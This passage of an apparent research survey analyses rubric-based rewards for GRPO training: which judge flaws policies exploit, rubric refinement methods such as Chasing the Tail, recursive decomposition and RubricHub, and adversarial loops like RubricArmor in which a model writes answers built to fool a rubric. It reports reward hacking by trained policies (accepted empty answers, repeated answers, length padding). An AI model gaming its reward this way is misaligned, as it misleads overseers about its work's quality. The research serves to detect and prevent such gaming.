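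They then ran GRPO for 300 steps in 36 main runs with seven judges. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of these runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by the judge's error rate alone identified the first one exploited in 6 of the 12 runs, and ranking them by the policy's rate alone did so in 2.

The error rate did nearly as well as exposure on the easier question of whether a policy exploits a pattern at all. A randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4 per cent of the time, and a higher error rate 93.7 per cent of the time. Exposure is mainly useful for deciding which of several bad flaws comes first.

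Exposure, the expected number of rewarded responses per step, also roughly predicts when a pattern will take off. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off. Above that level, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset. Lyu and colleagues' fitted curve gives an onset time of about 138 steps at an exposure of 2 and 67 steps at an exposure of 4.

In six further runs, they seeded just two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. They chose these so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different patterns, and recorded their predictions beforehand. Exposure predicted the correct pattern every time. Each onset fell within the predicted range but earlier than the central estimate.

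### Why hard prompts matter

Exploitation in the main runs occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It appeared in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy problems, which the original policy had solved five to seven times in eight attempts.

GRPO's normalisation offers an explanation. Take a group of eight responses with rewards of 1 or 0. On a hard prompt, suppose the judge accepts one correct answer and one exploit. On an easy prompt, suppose it accepts five correct answers and one exploit. The standard deviation is 0.433 in both groups, but the averages differ:

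| Prompt | Average reward | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Easy | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

An accepted exploit has three times the advantage on the hard prompt that it has on the easy one, and a rejected exploit has a third of the penalty. If the judge accepts a pattern half the time and the group averages stay the same, the pattern's average advantage is +0.58 on hard prompts, so training encourages it there, and −0.58 on easy ones, where training discourages it. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, an accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones early in training. A score that included this effect separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did.

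The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of difficulty, because the hard and easy problems came from the same two collections in different proportions. Difficulty may also make models try more tricks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in text games and found, without training the models, that most of them used the loopholes more often as the games got harder.

### A more accurate judge, and a patched one

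Lyu and colleagues retested the two judges that Huang, Zeng and colleagues had compared, a fine-tuned model and its base model. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9 per cent against 93.3), but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and the base model in only one. Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how a judge treats unusual ones. For example, the fine-tuned judge accepted one kind of empty answer on 63 per cent of problems, while the base model accepted it on 13 per cent.

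Another judge was 98.5 per cent accurate but accepted almost none of the 14 patterns, and the policy never exploited it, so greater accuracy is not itself the problem. This judge gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Huang, Zeng and colleagues also found such judges harder to fool.

To simulate patching the judge, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited, and the policy exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first in the original run. Exposure predicted the new outcome in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern only slightly more often than the average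 response, so GRPO barely reinforced it.

Exposure at the start of a run also doesn't predict what happens later. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the other pattern had replaced the first by step 300. Once most responses in a group use the same pattern, the average reward rises to that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern the judge accepts more often can still spread.

### How far the exposure result extends

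These experiments used one small policy and mathematics problems with reference answers rather than rubrics. They covered only patterns that Lyu and colleagues already knew to look for, and fine-tuning had introduced most of those patterns into the policy. Without fine-tuning, the policy exploited none of them in 300 steps, so the runs show how a policy uses patterns it already has but not how it would develop them.

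In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes. They found that policies that cheated more often at the start did not always come to rely on cheating sooner. The onset also depended on the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt and the order of the prompts, and going from easy to hard prompts made cheating worse. Lyu and colleagues kept these settings fixed, so their timing curve probably does not apply to other training setups.

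A flaw can also regularly reward wrong answers without those rewards becoming more common during training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. An audit before training predicted well which tasks would reward wrong code, but the share of rewards that went to wrong code did not grow over 400 steps, and the models did about as well on new tasks as those trained with stricter tests. A likely reason is that each accepted mistake worked on only one task, while an empty answer that a judge wrongly accepts may work on thousands.

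Rubric refinement should rank flaws by how likely the policy is to reach them. If the policy hardly ever writes the kind of response on which the judge often misapplies a criterion, fixing that criterion can wait until after less serious flaws that show up in every batch. Simulated attacks on a rubric can reveal what the judge would accept, but only the policy's own responses show how often the policy would benefit from a flaw.

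Prompts on which the rubric barely separates the responses are worth checking for marking errors, because GRPO turns even a tiny difference in score into a large advantage. The search has to be repeated after each repair, with new responses from the current policy, because blocking one exploit in Lyu and colleagues' runs delayed reward hacking by at most 20 steps.

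## Training experiments: refining rubrics by comparing strong responses

A developer can refine a rubric before training starts, using responses from models stronger than the policy, and then keep it fixed while the policy trains. Zhang and colleagues do this in *Chasing the Tail*. Their theorem implies that confusing excellent responses with good ones is harmful, so they look for very good responses that the rubric cannot distinguish and revise the rubric until it can.

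### The refinement loop

They call the basic step "refinement-through-differentiation". For each prompt, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and strong models supply a pool of responses. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Score every response in the pool with the current rubric.
2. Take the two responses with the highest scores.
3. Show GPT-4.1 the prompt, the rubric and the two responses, and ask for a revised rubric that separates good responses better.
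4. Go back to step 1 with the revised rubric.

GPT-4.1 may add, rewrite, split or delete criteria, and it gives each one a weight from 1 to 3. Under its instructions, each criterion should cover one fact, and the suggested target is for a response to fail about half of the criteria. The whole pool of responses is rescored each round, so the pair being compared can change as the rubric gets stricter.

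The instructions don't say which of the two responses is better or ask GPT-4.1 to decide, so it must find a difference and implicitly judge which response is better in that respect. If it judges wrongly, the next round will tend to pick responses with the same fault. The pool contains no responses from the policy, so the loop cannot address faults that only the policy has.

### A medical example

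One prompt describes a young girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye and a long history of using decongestants. She now has chills, double vision when she looks sideways, and a swollen optic disc. The likely diagnosis is cavernous sinus thrombosis, an emergency in which a blood clot forms in a large vein behind the eyes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two responses, A and B. Both gave the right diagnosis, called it an emergency and explained the symptoms. Under the first rubric, with nine criteria worth 20 points, each lost only the 2 points for a medical disclaimer, so they tied at 18/20. The revised rubric has twelve criteria worth 27 points. These changes affected the totals:

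| Criterion | Old weight | New weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis | – | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Other cranial nerves may be affected | – | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Avoids an incorrect main diagnosis | – | 3 | Met | Met |
| High-dose intravenous antibiotics | 1 | 2 | Met | Met |
| **Total score, A and B** | | | **18/20 → 25/27** | **18/20 → 22/27** |

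If these two responses made up a GRPO group, the first rubric would give both an advantage of zero, and the revised one would give +1 to A and −1 to B.

The criterion on imaging is an improvement, because a doctor would want the scan. The point about other nerves is less convincing, because Response A mentions none of the nerves that the criterion lists. The paper may have printed a shortened version of A, but otherwise the judge may have credited A by mistake. Response B also explains more clearly how an infected tear duct could have led to the clot. If GPT-4.1 had started from that difference, it might have written a criterion that put B ahead.

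### Results after training

The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Zhang and colleagues trained it with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used 5,000 prompts in each of two general sets, 5,000 in health and 1,147 in finance. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained policy's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, the assistant model from the same family. GPT-4.1 did not see the rubric and was told to ignore length.

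The "weaker" pair came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "strong" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "varied" pairs came from an enlarged pool of 16 responses per prompt by leading models from several companies. A baseline policy was trained simply to imitate two Gemini 2.5 Pro responses per prompt. The last two columns are scores on HealthBench and on PRBench-Finance, a similar benchmark with criteria written by finance professionals.

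| Training | General, curated | General, LMArena | Health | Finance | HealthBench | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 4.1% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 0.172 | 0.174 |
| Imitation | 35.9% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 26.0% | 0.300 | 0.222 |
| First rubric | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 | 0.269 |
| One weaker pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 | 0.269 |
| One strong pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 | 0.284 |
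| Four strong pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 | 0.296 |
| Four varied strong pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 | 0.302 |

Replacing the first rubric with the most refined one raised the win rate by 12.7 points in health and 12.4 in finance, far more than the roughly 2 points that the choice of test prompts could explain. The gains on general prompts were smaller, at 8.4 and 5.4 points.

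Imitation is a useful baseline because it uses the same kind of strong responses as rubric refinement. On the curated general prompts and in health, imitating Gemini worked better than training on the first rubric, and about as well as training on a rubric refined with one strong pair. In both sets, training on a rubric outperformed imitation only after several rounds of refinement.

The table is less clear about why refinement helped. Zhang and colleagues conclude from it that the compared responses should be strong and varied. Replacing one weaker pair with one strong pair added between 0.3 and 4.1 points to the win rate, and going from one strong pair to four added between 1.6 and 6.7 points. They didn't train a policy on a rubric refined with four weaker pairs, so we can't tell how much of the final gain depends on strong responses and how much comes from giving GPT-4.1 more attempts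 to revise the rubric. They also didn't test a simpler control, in which GPT-4.1 revises its rubric four times without seeing any responses.

The evidence for using varied pairs is weaker still. They added 3.0 points in health and 1.0 or less elsewhere, and some of that gain may have come from the larger pool, which gave the refinement loop more responses to choose from. Varied pairs scored higher in all six columns, so they probably have a small benefit.

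### Longer runs

Zhang and colleagues looked for over-optimisation directly by running separate, longer training in health and finance and tracking the win rate and the benchmark score throughout. Both measures peaked early and then fell quickly with the first rubric, or with one refined using a single pair of responses. They stayed high for much longer with the rubric refined using varied pairs of strong responses, but eventually fell.

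This is the best evidence in the paper that refinement limits over-optimisation. Benchmark scores fell along with the win rate, so the decline does not only reflect GPT-4.1's judgments. The result also fits the theory that a proxy can withstand more optimisation before quality drops if it is right about more of the top responses.

But the delay is measured in training steps, while the theory is about KL divergence. A rubric that moved the policy more slowly would also postpone the decline, even if it were no more accurate. Slower movement can't fully explain the results, because the refined rubrics also led to better policies in the main runs, which were all the same length within each field. A plot of quality against KL divergence, like those of Gao and colleagues, would separate the two effects.

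If the policy trained on the first rubric had already passed its peak when training ended, stopping earlier could have closed some of the gap in the main results.

### Are the refined rubrics more accurate about strong responses?

If the theory explains the gains, refined rubrics should be better at ranking strong responses. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 training prompts. They took pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B to represent the high-reward region, and pairs from the untrained policy to represent the low-reward region. Then they checked how often the rubric preferred the same response as GPT-4.1:

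| Rubric | Strong responses | Weaker responses |
|---|---|---|
| First rubric | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One weaker pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One strong pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four strong pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four varied strong pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

As predicted, refinement mostly improved the ranking of strong responses. The figures are below 50 per cent because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, so a rubric that often gave responses tied scores would do worse than random guessing.

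That makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose a rubric gives tied scores to 30 per cent of pairs and ranks 58 per cent of the others correctly, so its accuracy on this measure is 41 per cent. If a revision halves the ties but ranks the untied pairs no better, accuracy rises to 49 per cent, an increase close to the one in the table.

Even poor criteria can break ties. *RuACT* (2026) split criteria that no longer separated responses into finer ones, then measured how often the resulting scores agreed with the verdicts of judges who did not know the scores, giving half credit for ties. The finer criteria cut the share of tied pairs from 34 to 11 per cent and raised agreement from 57.7 to 60.8 per cent. When the finer criteria were shuffled, even fewer pairs tied, but agreement fell to 53.6 per cent.

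Removing the half credit converts those figures to Zhang and colleagues' measure, assuming that ties were equally common among the pairs on which the judges had a preference. This gives agreement of about 40.7 per cent before the split and 48.8 per cent with the shuffled criteria. Mismatched criteria would therefore have produced nearly the same rise as four rounds of refinement, while making the ranking worse. Refined rubrics did train better policies, so their criteria can't be that bad, but this test alone does not show that they rank strong responses more accurately.

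The last two rows of the table also fit the theory poorly. Rubrics refined on varied pairs trained the better policy in every column of the results, yet they were slightly less accurate on strong responses (47.9 against 49.2 per cent) and slightly more accurate on weaker ones (69.8 against 68.9). If accuracy on strong responses determines how good the policy becomes, these rubrics should have been more accurate on them. Both gaps are smaller than their sampling error, so they don't refute the theory, but the accuracy figures cannot explain the advantage of varied pairs.

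The weaker responses may also matter more than the labels suggest. They came from the policy at the start of training, and those are the first responses GRPO has to rank. Likewise, in the formula in Theorem 1, the top of the ranking is decisive only once optimisation is fairly strong.

### A rubric writer that is also the final judge

GPT-4.1 wrote and revised the rubrics, and it also judged the policies to produce the win rates. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used one model for both tasks, following the simulation by Gao and colleagues. If one model wrote the rubrics and another judged the policies, a poor result could arise just because the two rated quality differently. With a single model, the rubrics differ mainly in the responses used to refine them.

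This makes sense for comparing ways of refining a rubric, but it affects how wins should be interpreted. Each round can add more of GPT-4.1's preferences to the reward, so GPT-4.1 should more strongly prefer responses from a policy trained on a rubric revised four times, whether or not those preferences are sound. The varied pool also included responses by GPT-4.1 itself and by five other OpenAI models.

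*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges overrate their own outputs, and those of related models, even on criteria that a program could check. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two responses directly, as GPT-4.1 did here. On medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and that removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. Neither result applies directly, because GPT-4.1 compared two Qwen models. Self-preference would matter here to the extent that training on GPT-4.1's criteria had taught the policy to write more like GPT-4.1.

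The benchmarks are the main reason to think that the policies really improved. Professionals in each field wrote the benchmark criteria, and scores on both benchmarks rose with refinement. In the comparison with reward models, Zhang and colleagues treated a higher win rate without a higher HealthBench score as a sign that the policy had only learned to score well with the judge. With the refined rubrics, the HealthBench score rose along with the win rate.

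The test is not strict, however, because policies can score higher on HealthBench by covering more points while their answers get worse overall. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the rubric revisions gives some reason to worry about this. They had GPT-4.1 describe how the health rubrics changed after one round, and grouped the changes by type. The largest group, 16.7 per cent of the changes, required responses to state or justify something explicitly. Only 6.6 per cent added a penalty or prohibition. The second-largest group, 11.7 per cent, is more encouraging because it moved the focus from superficial qualities to substance.

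The weaker pair accounted for 56.5 per cent of the penalties. This is to be expected, because two excellent answers rarely contain a blatant mistake and usually differ in something that one includes and the other leaves out. Comparing strong responses may therefore add to the bias towards including more that Mahmoud and colleagues found in their rubrics.

Having a second judge from another company compare the same responses without a rubric would have answered much of this with little extra work. GPT-4.1 did judge without the rubric, and it preferred the more refined policies, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the model they had started from. But Mahmoud and colleagues started from a working assistant. Zhang and colleagues did not, so their policy had far more to gain from almost any sensible reward.

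### Splitting the criteria that most responses meet

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, look for weak criteria instead of tied responses. They split any criterion that nearly every good response meets, because it doesn't help distinguish those responses. They call this method recursive rubric decomposition.

A language model first writes a rubric from the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones. The method rejects a proposal if it overlaps with or contradicts an existing criterion, or if it favours the responses of a small model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. Splitting continues until the method has rejected 15 proposals. On one benchmark the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about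 20.

Shen and colleagues justify this with a bound on how often a rubric picks the wrong response from a pair. Suppose there are m criteria with equal weights, and each leans towards the better response by an average of μ, with noise of variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two criteria's noise. Then

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−(μ²/2σ²) × m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ))

The last fraction is the same effective number that limits ensembles of reward models. With ρ = 0.1, going from 7 criteria to 20 raises it from 4.4 to 6.9, which is worthwhile, but with ρ = 0.5 the same change raises it only from 1.75 to 1.9. New criteria therefore help if they measure something the existing ones don't. The bound also assumes that each criterion favours the better response on average.

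The method gives correlated criteria less weight to limit double counting. For example, if three criteria have equal variance, two have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is unrelated to either, the weights are in the proportions 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The two similar criteria together then count 1.5 times as much as the third, instead of twice. Compared with equal weights, this weighting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.2 to 73.7 per cent on PPE, a set of 10,200 human preferences between chatbot responses. That is a clearer benefit than other attempts to improve the weights have shown.

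Shen and colleagues also compared their method with Zhang and colleagues' method. The first two columns below show GPT-4o's accuracy in choosing the better of two responses on JudgeBench (a set of difficult questions) and PPE. The last two show Qwen3-4B's scores on BiGGen Bench (general tasks) and the hard part of HealthBench, after training on 4,000 everyday prompts with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

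| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE | BiGGen Bench | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% | 78.5 | 57.0 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | – | – |
| Written from prompt and responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 79.2 | 59.3 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6% | 66.4% | 78.6 | 58.7 |
| Recursive decomposition | 73.3% | 73.7% | 82.8 | 61.7 |

The untrained policy scored 77.9 and 55.9 on the last two. Recursive decomposition did best throughout, and also when Llama 3.1 8B was the policy.

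In this outside test, *Chasing the Tail* did only slightly better than rubrics written once with access to sample responses, and it did slightly worse in training Qwen. Shen and colleagues used a different rubric writer and different prompts, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. Even so, the large gains that Zhang and colleagues measured may depend partly on their setup. One difference is that their first rubric came from the prompt alone, which was by far the worst way to write one in Shen and colleagues' tests.

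The source of the sample responses mattered more than the recursive decomposition. With samples from GPT-4o alone, recursive decomposition scored 62.3 per cent on JudgeBench, below the 66.8 per cent for an unrefined rubric written with Gemini's responses as well. With samples from Gemini alone, it scored 72.4 per cent. Replacing Gemini with the small Llama model lowered the score to 60.3 per cent. This supports Zhang and colleagues' advice to compare strong responses, though some of the benefit may be that Gemini answered correctly where GPT-4o did not.

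During training, the reward rose by up to 160 per cent with recursive decomposition and by only 10 to 20 per cent with the other rubrics. These percentages are weak evidence about quality because each came from the same rubric used for training. A policy that starts at 0.3 under a strict rubric has room to improve by 160 per cent, to 0.78, while one that starts at 0.8 under a lenient rubric can improve by at most 25 per cent. Shen and colleagues did not track an independent measure of quality during training, and both of their final benchmarks also use rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting criteria delays over-optimisation.

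Some of the resulting rubrics would reward bad answers. One prompt is a request for the shortest possible sales email about making websites faster. The first rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final one has 30 criteria and no word limit. One vague criterion still gives credit for brevity, while others give credit for an analogy, a metaphor, case studies, statistics, dollar amounts, a list of the technologies used and an outline of the process. An email that met most of them could not be short. Another prompt is a question about how many apples are left if there are ten today and someone ate one yesterday, and the final rubric gives credit for a creative, story-like interpretation.

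The splitting rule helps explain this. If most responses already keep to a word limit, the rule marks the limit for replacement, even though it is one of the few things the user asked for. The replacements must be things that some responses lack, which favours unusual extras. The filter that compares GPT-4o with a small model won't catch the problem if GPT-4o includes more of those extras. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this filter can fail where people prefer brevity or caution, and advise switching it off in those cases.

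Discarding criteria that every response meets is also risky once training starts. A word limit that all current responses respect gives GRPO no training signal, but it would start to matter as soon as the policy began to write longer responses.

### RubricHub, a refined rubric that others have audited

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to about 110,000 prompts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* classes this method as a way of writing rubrics and recursive decomposition as a way of improving them. However, the two overlap, since both revise a first draft of the rubric before training.

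RubricHub builds its rubrics in three stages. First, a language model writes criteria using a sample response and a list of principles, such as that each criterion should test only one thing. Next, the method merges drafts from several leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so that no single model's preferences dominate. Finally, it shows a model two responses that score highly under the merged drafts, asks what makes an answer exceptional rather than excellent, and turns the qualities the model identifies into extra criteria. This last stage resembles one round of Zhang and colleagues' loop, except that it adds criteria without rewriting or deleting existing ones.

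Li and colleagues measured each stage by training Qwen3-14B-Base on the rubrics it produced:

| Stages included | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, prompt only | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| + sample response and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| + merged drafts | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| + criteria from two top responses | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Comparing top responses added 1.2 points on HealthBench and 3.9 on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark. Every stage helped. The largest gain on HealthBench came from showing the rubric writer a response at all, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' results.

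The whole process made a larger difference. Li and colleagues kept the prompts from Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset but replaced the rubrics, and the policy's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1, although newer and stronger models wrote the replacements. Their best policy, which also learned from examples selected with the rubrics, scored 69.3, compared with 67.2 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7. Training on rubrics evidently taught the policy to give the kind of answer HealthBench rewards but did not bring it close to GPT-5 in scientific knowledge.

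Li and colleagues tried adding criteria that subtract points for faults, but the HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 63.2. They attributed the drop to the judge, which marks such criteria less accurately, and kept only criteria with positive weights. That was reasonable given the score, but a benchmark that rewards coverage will tend to favour rubrics that also reward coverage.

They also report that accuracy, completeness and communication on HealthBench all rose together during training, and take this as a sign that the policy was not over-optimising any one of them. That is not enough evidence, because HealthBench scores also rose in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a strong judge and RubricHub's rubrics, yet judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

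The rubrics in that run had therefore already been refined by comparing top responses, and the policy still exploited what they left out. Ryu and colleagues' policy repeated a whole answer several times. Leading models presumably don't do this, so comparing their best responses would not have shown the need for a criterion against it.

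## Adversarial tests: refining rubrics against responses built to cheat them

Developers can learn what a rubric should reward from good responses, but they need bad responses that get full marks to find out what it fails to check. Leading models rarely write such responses when asked for a good answer, so several methods published in 2026 have a language model write them on purpose. Each successful cheat points to a missing or badly worded criterion, which the developer can fix before training starts.

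### The attack-and-repair loop

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a loop of this kind, which they call RubricArmor. A language model first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. All criteria have equal weight, so the reward is the share of criteria that a response meets. Each round then runs as follows:

1. An attacker reads the prompt, the rubric and a record of earlier attempts. It writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion but still fail the user, and it describes the defect.
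2. The rubric judge marks the answer one criterion at a time. The attack counts only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge sees the prompt, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the rubric. It decides whether the defect is real and whether it does serious harm.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this defect and similar ones.
5. The rubric judge marks the same answer with the revised rubric, and the answer must now fail at least one criterion. A reviewer must also agree that the new criterion catches the confirmed defect, that the other sound criteria are intact and that no correct answer loses out.

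If no revision passes both tests, the old rubric stays in place. The record lists every attack, its outcome and every accepted repair, and the repair model uses it to avoid undoing earlier fixes. The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted repair.

In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. Suppose this is the rubric's only criterion, and the repair adds "does not place Paris outside Europe". The faulty answer then scores 1/2, while the plain answer "Paris" scores 2/2. GRPO would have treated the two answers alike under the original rubric, but now it favours the plain one. The reviewer is there to reject repairs such as "states that Paris is in Europe", which would also catch the error but would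 make the plain answer lose a mark.

In the other example, the rubric requires a definition of convergence but doesn't include the correct one, so a wrong definition passes. The revised criterion includes the correct definition.

The test for accepting a repair is fairly weak, because the faulty answer only has to score lower than before, not lower than an honest answer. With five criteria, a faulty answer that fails one still scores 0.8 and would beat an honest answer that leaves out two required points and scores 0.6.

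Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*. The attacker's model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric, and a rubric passes only if the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher than the attack. Few rubrics pass. On tasks where Dai and colleagues adopted a repair, new attacks' average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01, and the honest answer scored higher on only a third of those tasks.

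### Accuracy at picking the better response

Yang and colleagues measured the quality of their rubrics with preference benchmarks. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A judge scores both responses using the rubric, and the rubric counts as correct if the better response scores higher. Ties count as half. The nine test sets came from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RM-Bench. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small differences in content despite differences in style. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, wrote the rubrics for every method in the table, and GPT-4.1-mini applied them.

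| Rubric | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written from the prompt, unrefined | 70.11% |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 72.11% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 73.97% |
| RubricArmor | 77.09% |
| RubricArmor, defects described but no answers written | 71.69% |
| RubricArmor, answers written without deliberate defects | 72.80% |

RubricArmor outperformed the unrefined rubric on all nine sets and every rival on seven. The gains were largest where answers are either right or wrong. They were 12 to 13 points on JudgeBench's knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, compared with 4 points on RM-Bench's chat questions. RubricArmor requires each criterion to state the facts needed to apply it, so a repaired rubric may contain the correct answer. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving the model several more attempts at the problem.

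Results with other rubric writers support this reading. On JudgeBench as a whole, RubricArmor raised Flash-Lite's accuracy from 62.1 to 73.6 per cent. GLM-5.1, a stronger model, reached 85.4 per cent with unrefined rubrics, and RubricArmor added only 0.9 points. Switching to the stronger rubric writer therefore improved accuracy more than refining the weaker one's rubrics. But on RewardBench's hard chat questions, where the worse response departs subtly from the instructions, RubricArmor added 5.4 points for GLM-5.1 and 4.1 for Flash-Lite. The loop seems to help strong writers more with instructions than with facts.

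### Why the concrete bad answer matters

The last two rows of the table give results with parts of the attack removed. In one variant, the attacker only describes possible defects, and the repair model acts on the descriptions. This variant amounts to asking a model to criticise its own rubric, and it gained only 1.6 points over the unrefined version. On the hard chat questions, accuracy fell from 74.7 to 69.1 per cent, perhaps because the repairs penalised faults that good answers do not have.

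The other variant, in which the attacker writes an answer that meets the rubric without trying to make it bad, gained 2.7 points. The full method gained 7.0, more than the two variants combined. But both variants also skip the quality judge's confirmation, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the full method's advantage comes from making the answer deliberately bad and how much from checking that it is bad.

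Accuracy rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on JudgeBench, whereas recursive decomposition nearly tripled the size of its rubrics. Most repairs must therefore have reworded or replaced criteria, which limits the compute needed for grading and avoids adding more and more demands for content.

Yang and colleagues interpret the levelling-off as convergence on a sound rubric. It could also mean that the attacker failed to find the exploits that remained. After the first repair during training, Dai and colleagues' attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues count only attacks that receive full marks. Still, a rubric that withstands three attacks by one small model may be easy to cheat.

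*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea without relying on preferences. It used each generated rubric to rank responses from eight models, then compared that ranking with the one from an expert's rubric. In one step of the method, a model writes weak answers that the rubric may overlook, and a reviewer who has not seen the rubric lists their defects. This step raised the average rank correlation with the experts from 0.362 to 0.388, the largest gain of any step in the first round of refinement. It also increased the average rubric from 24.6 to 28.3 criteria, so adversarial testing does not always keep rubrics short.

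### Training on the repaired rubrics

Yang and colleagues then used five methods to write rubrics for 2,000 real user prompts, and trained three Qwen policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters on the rubrics with GRPO. They tested each policy on BiGGen Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The last two give win rates, which they reported both as measured and after a statistical correction for length or style. RubricArmor was best in 13 of the 15 combinations of policy and measure. Most of its margins over *Chasing the Tail* were under 2 points, about the sampling error of a single win rate on 500 prompts, but nearly all of them favoured RubricArmor.

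Both exceptions came from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 28.9% | 50.8% | 53.5% |
| Unrefined | 32.9% | 30.2% | 52.0% | 54.1% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0% | 31.9% | 56.7% | 55.0% |
| RubricArmor | 39.6% | 33.6% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

*Chasing the Tail* was slightly ahead of RubricArmor on the uncorrected win rates (by 0.06 points on Arena-Hard) and behind on the corrected ones. The table only partly supports Yang and colleagues' conclusion that RubricArmor's policies improve by completing the task properly, not by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. The correction cut RubricArmor's AlpacaEval gain from 11.9 points to 4.7, so length still accounts for much of it. Length accounts for even more of *Chasing the Tail*'s gain, which fell from 12.3 points to 3.0.

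Results on the hard part of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, are more encouraging. Training raised the communication scores of all three RubricArmor policies by 2.5 to 3.6 points and lowered those of all three *Chasing the Tail* policies. This suggests that the repaired rubrics did not merely reward coverage, which would probably have lowered communication scores.

Yang and colleagues call these results "indirect evidence" that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking. That description is fair because they report only final scores, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues reported quality throughout training in their audit.

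Dai and colleagues separately measured the effect of adding the attacker to a system that also writes its own training prompts. The policy's length-penalised score on HealthBench Professional rose from 0.506 to 0.533. They kept repairing the rubrics during training, so the gain does not show how much it would help to repair them only beforehand.

### Testing rubrics with impossible tasks

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generated rubrics reward bluffing, using 169 questions that cannot honestly be answered in the way the user demands. Each question comes with a small set of documents that do not support a definite answer, for example because the sources conflict or the key evidence is missing. A certificate, which the rubric writer never sees, lists what an honest response may and may not claim.

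A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 then writes an adversarial answer designed to score well on the rubric, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scores both this answer and a prepared honest one. The rubric counts as exploited if the adversarial answer scores at least as high as the honest one and Opus judges that it breaks the certificate.

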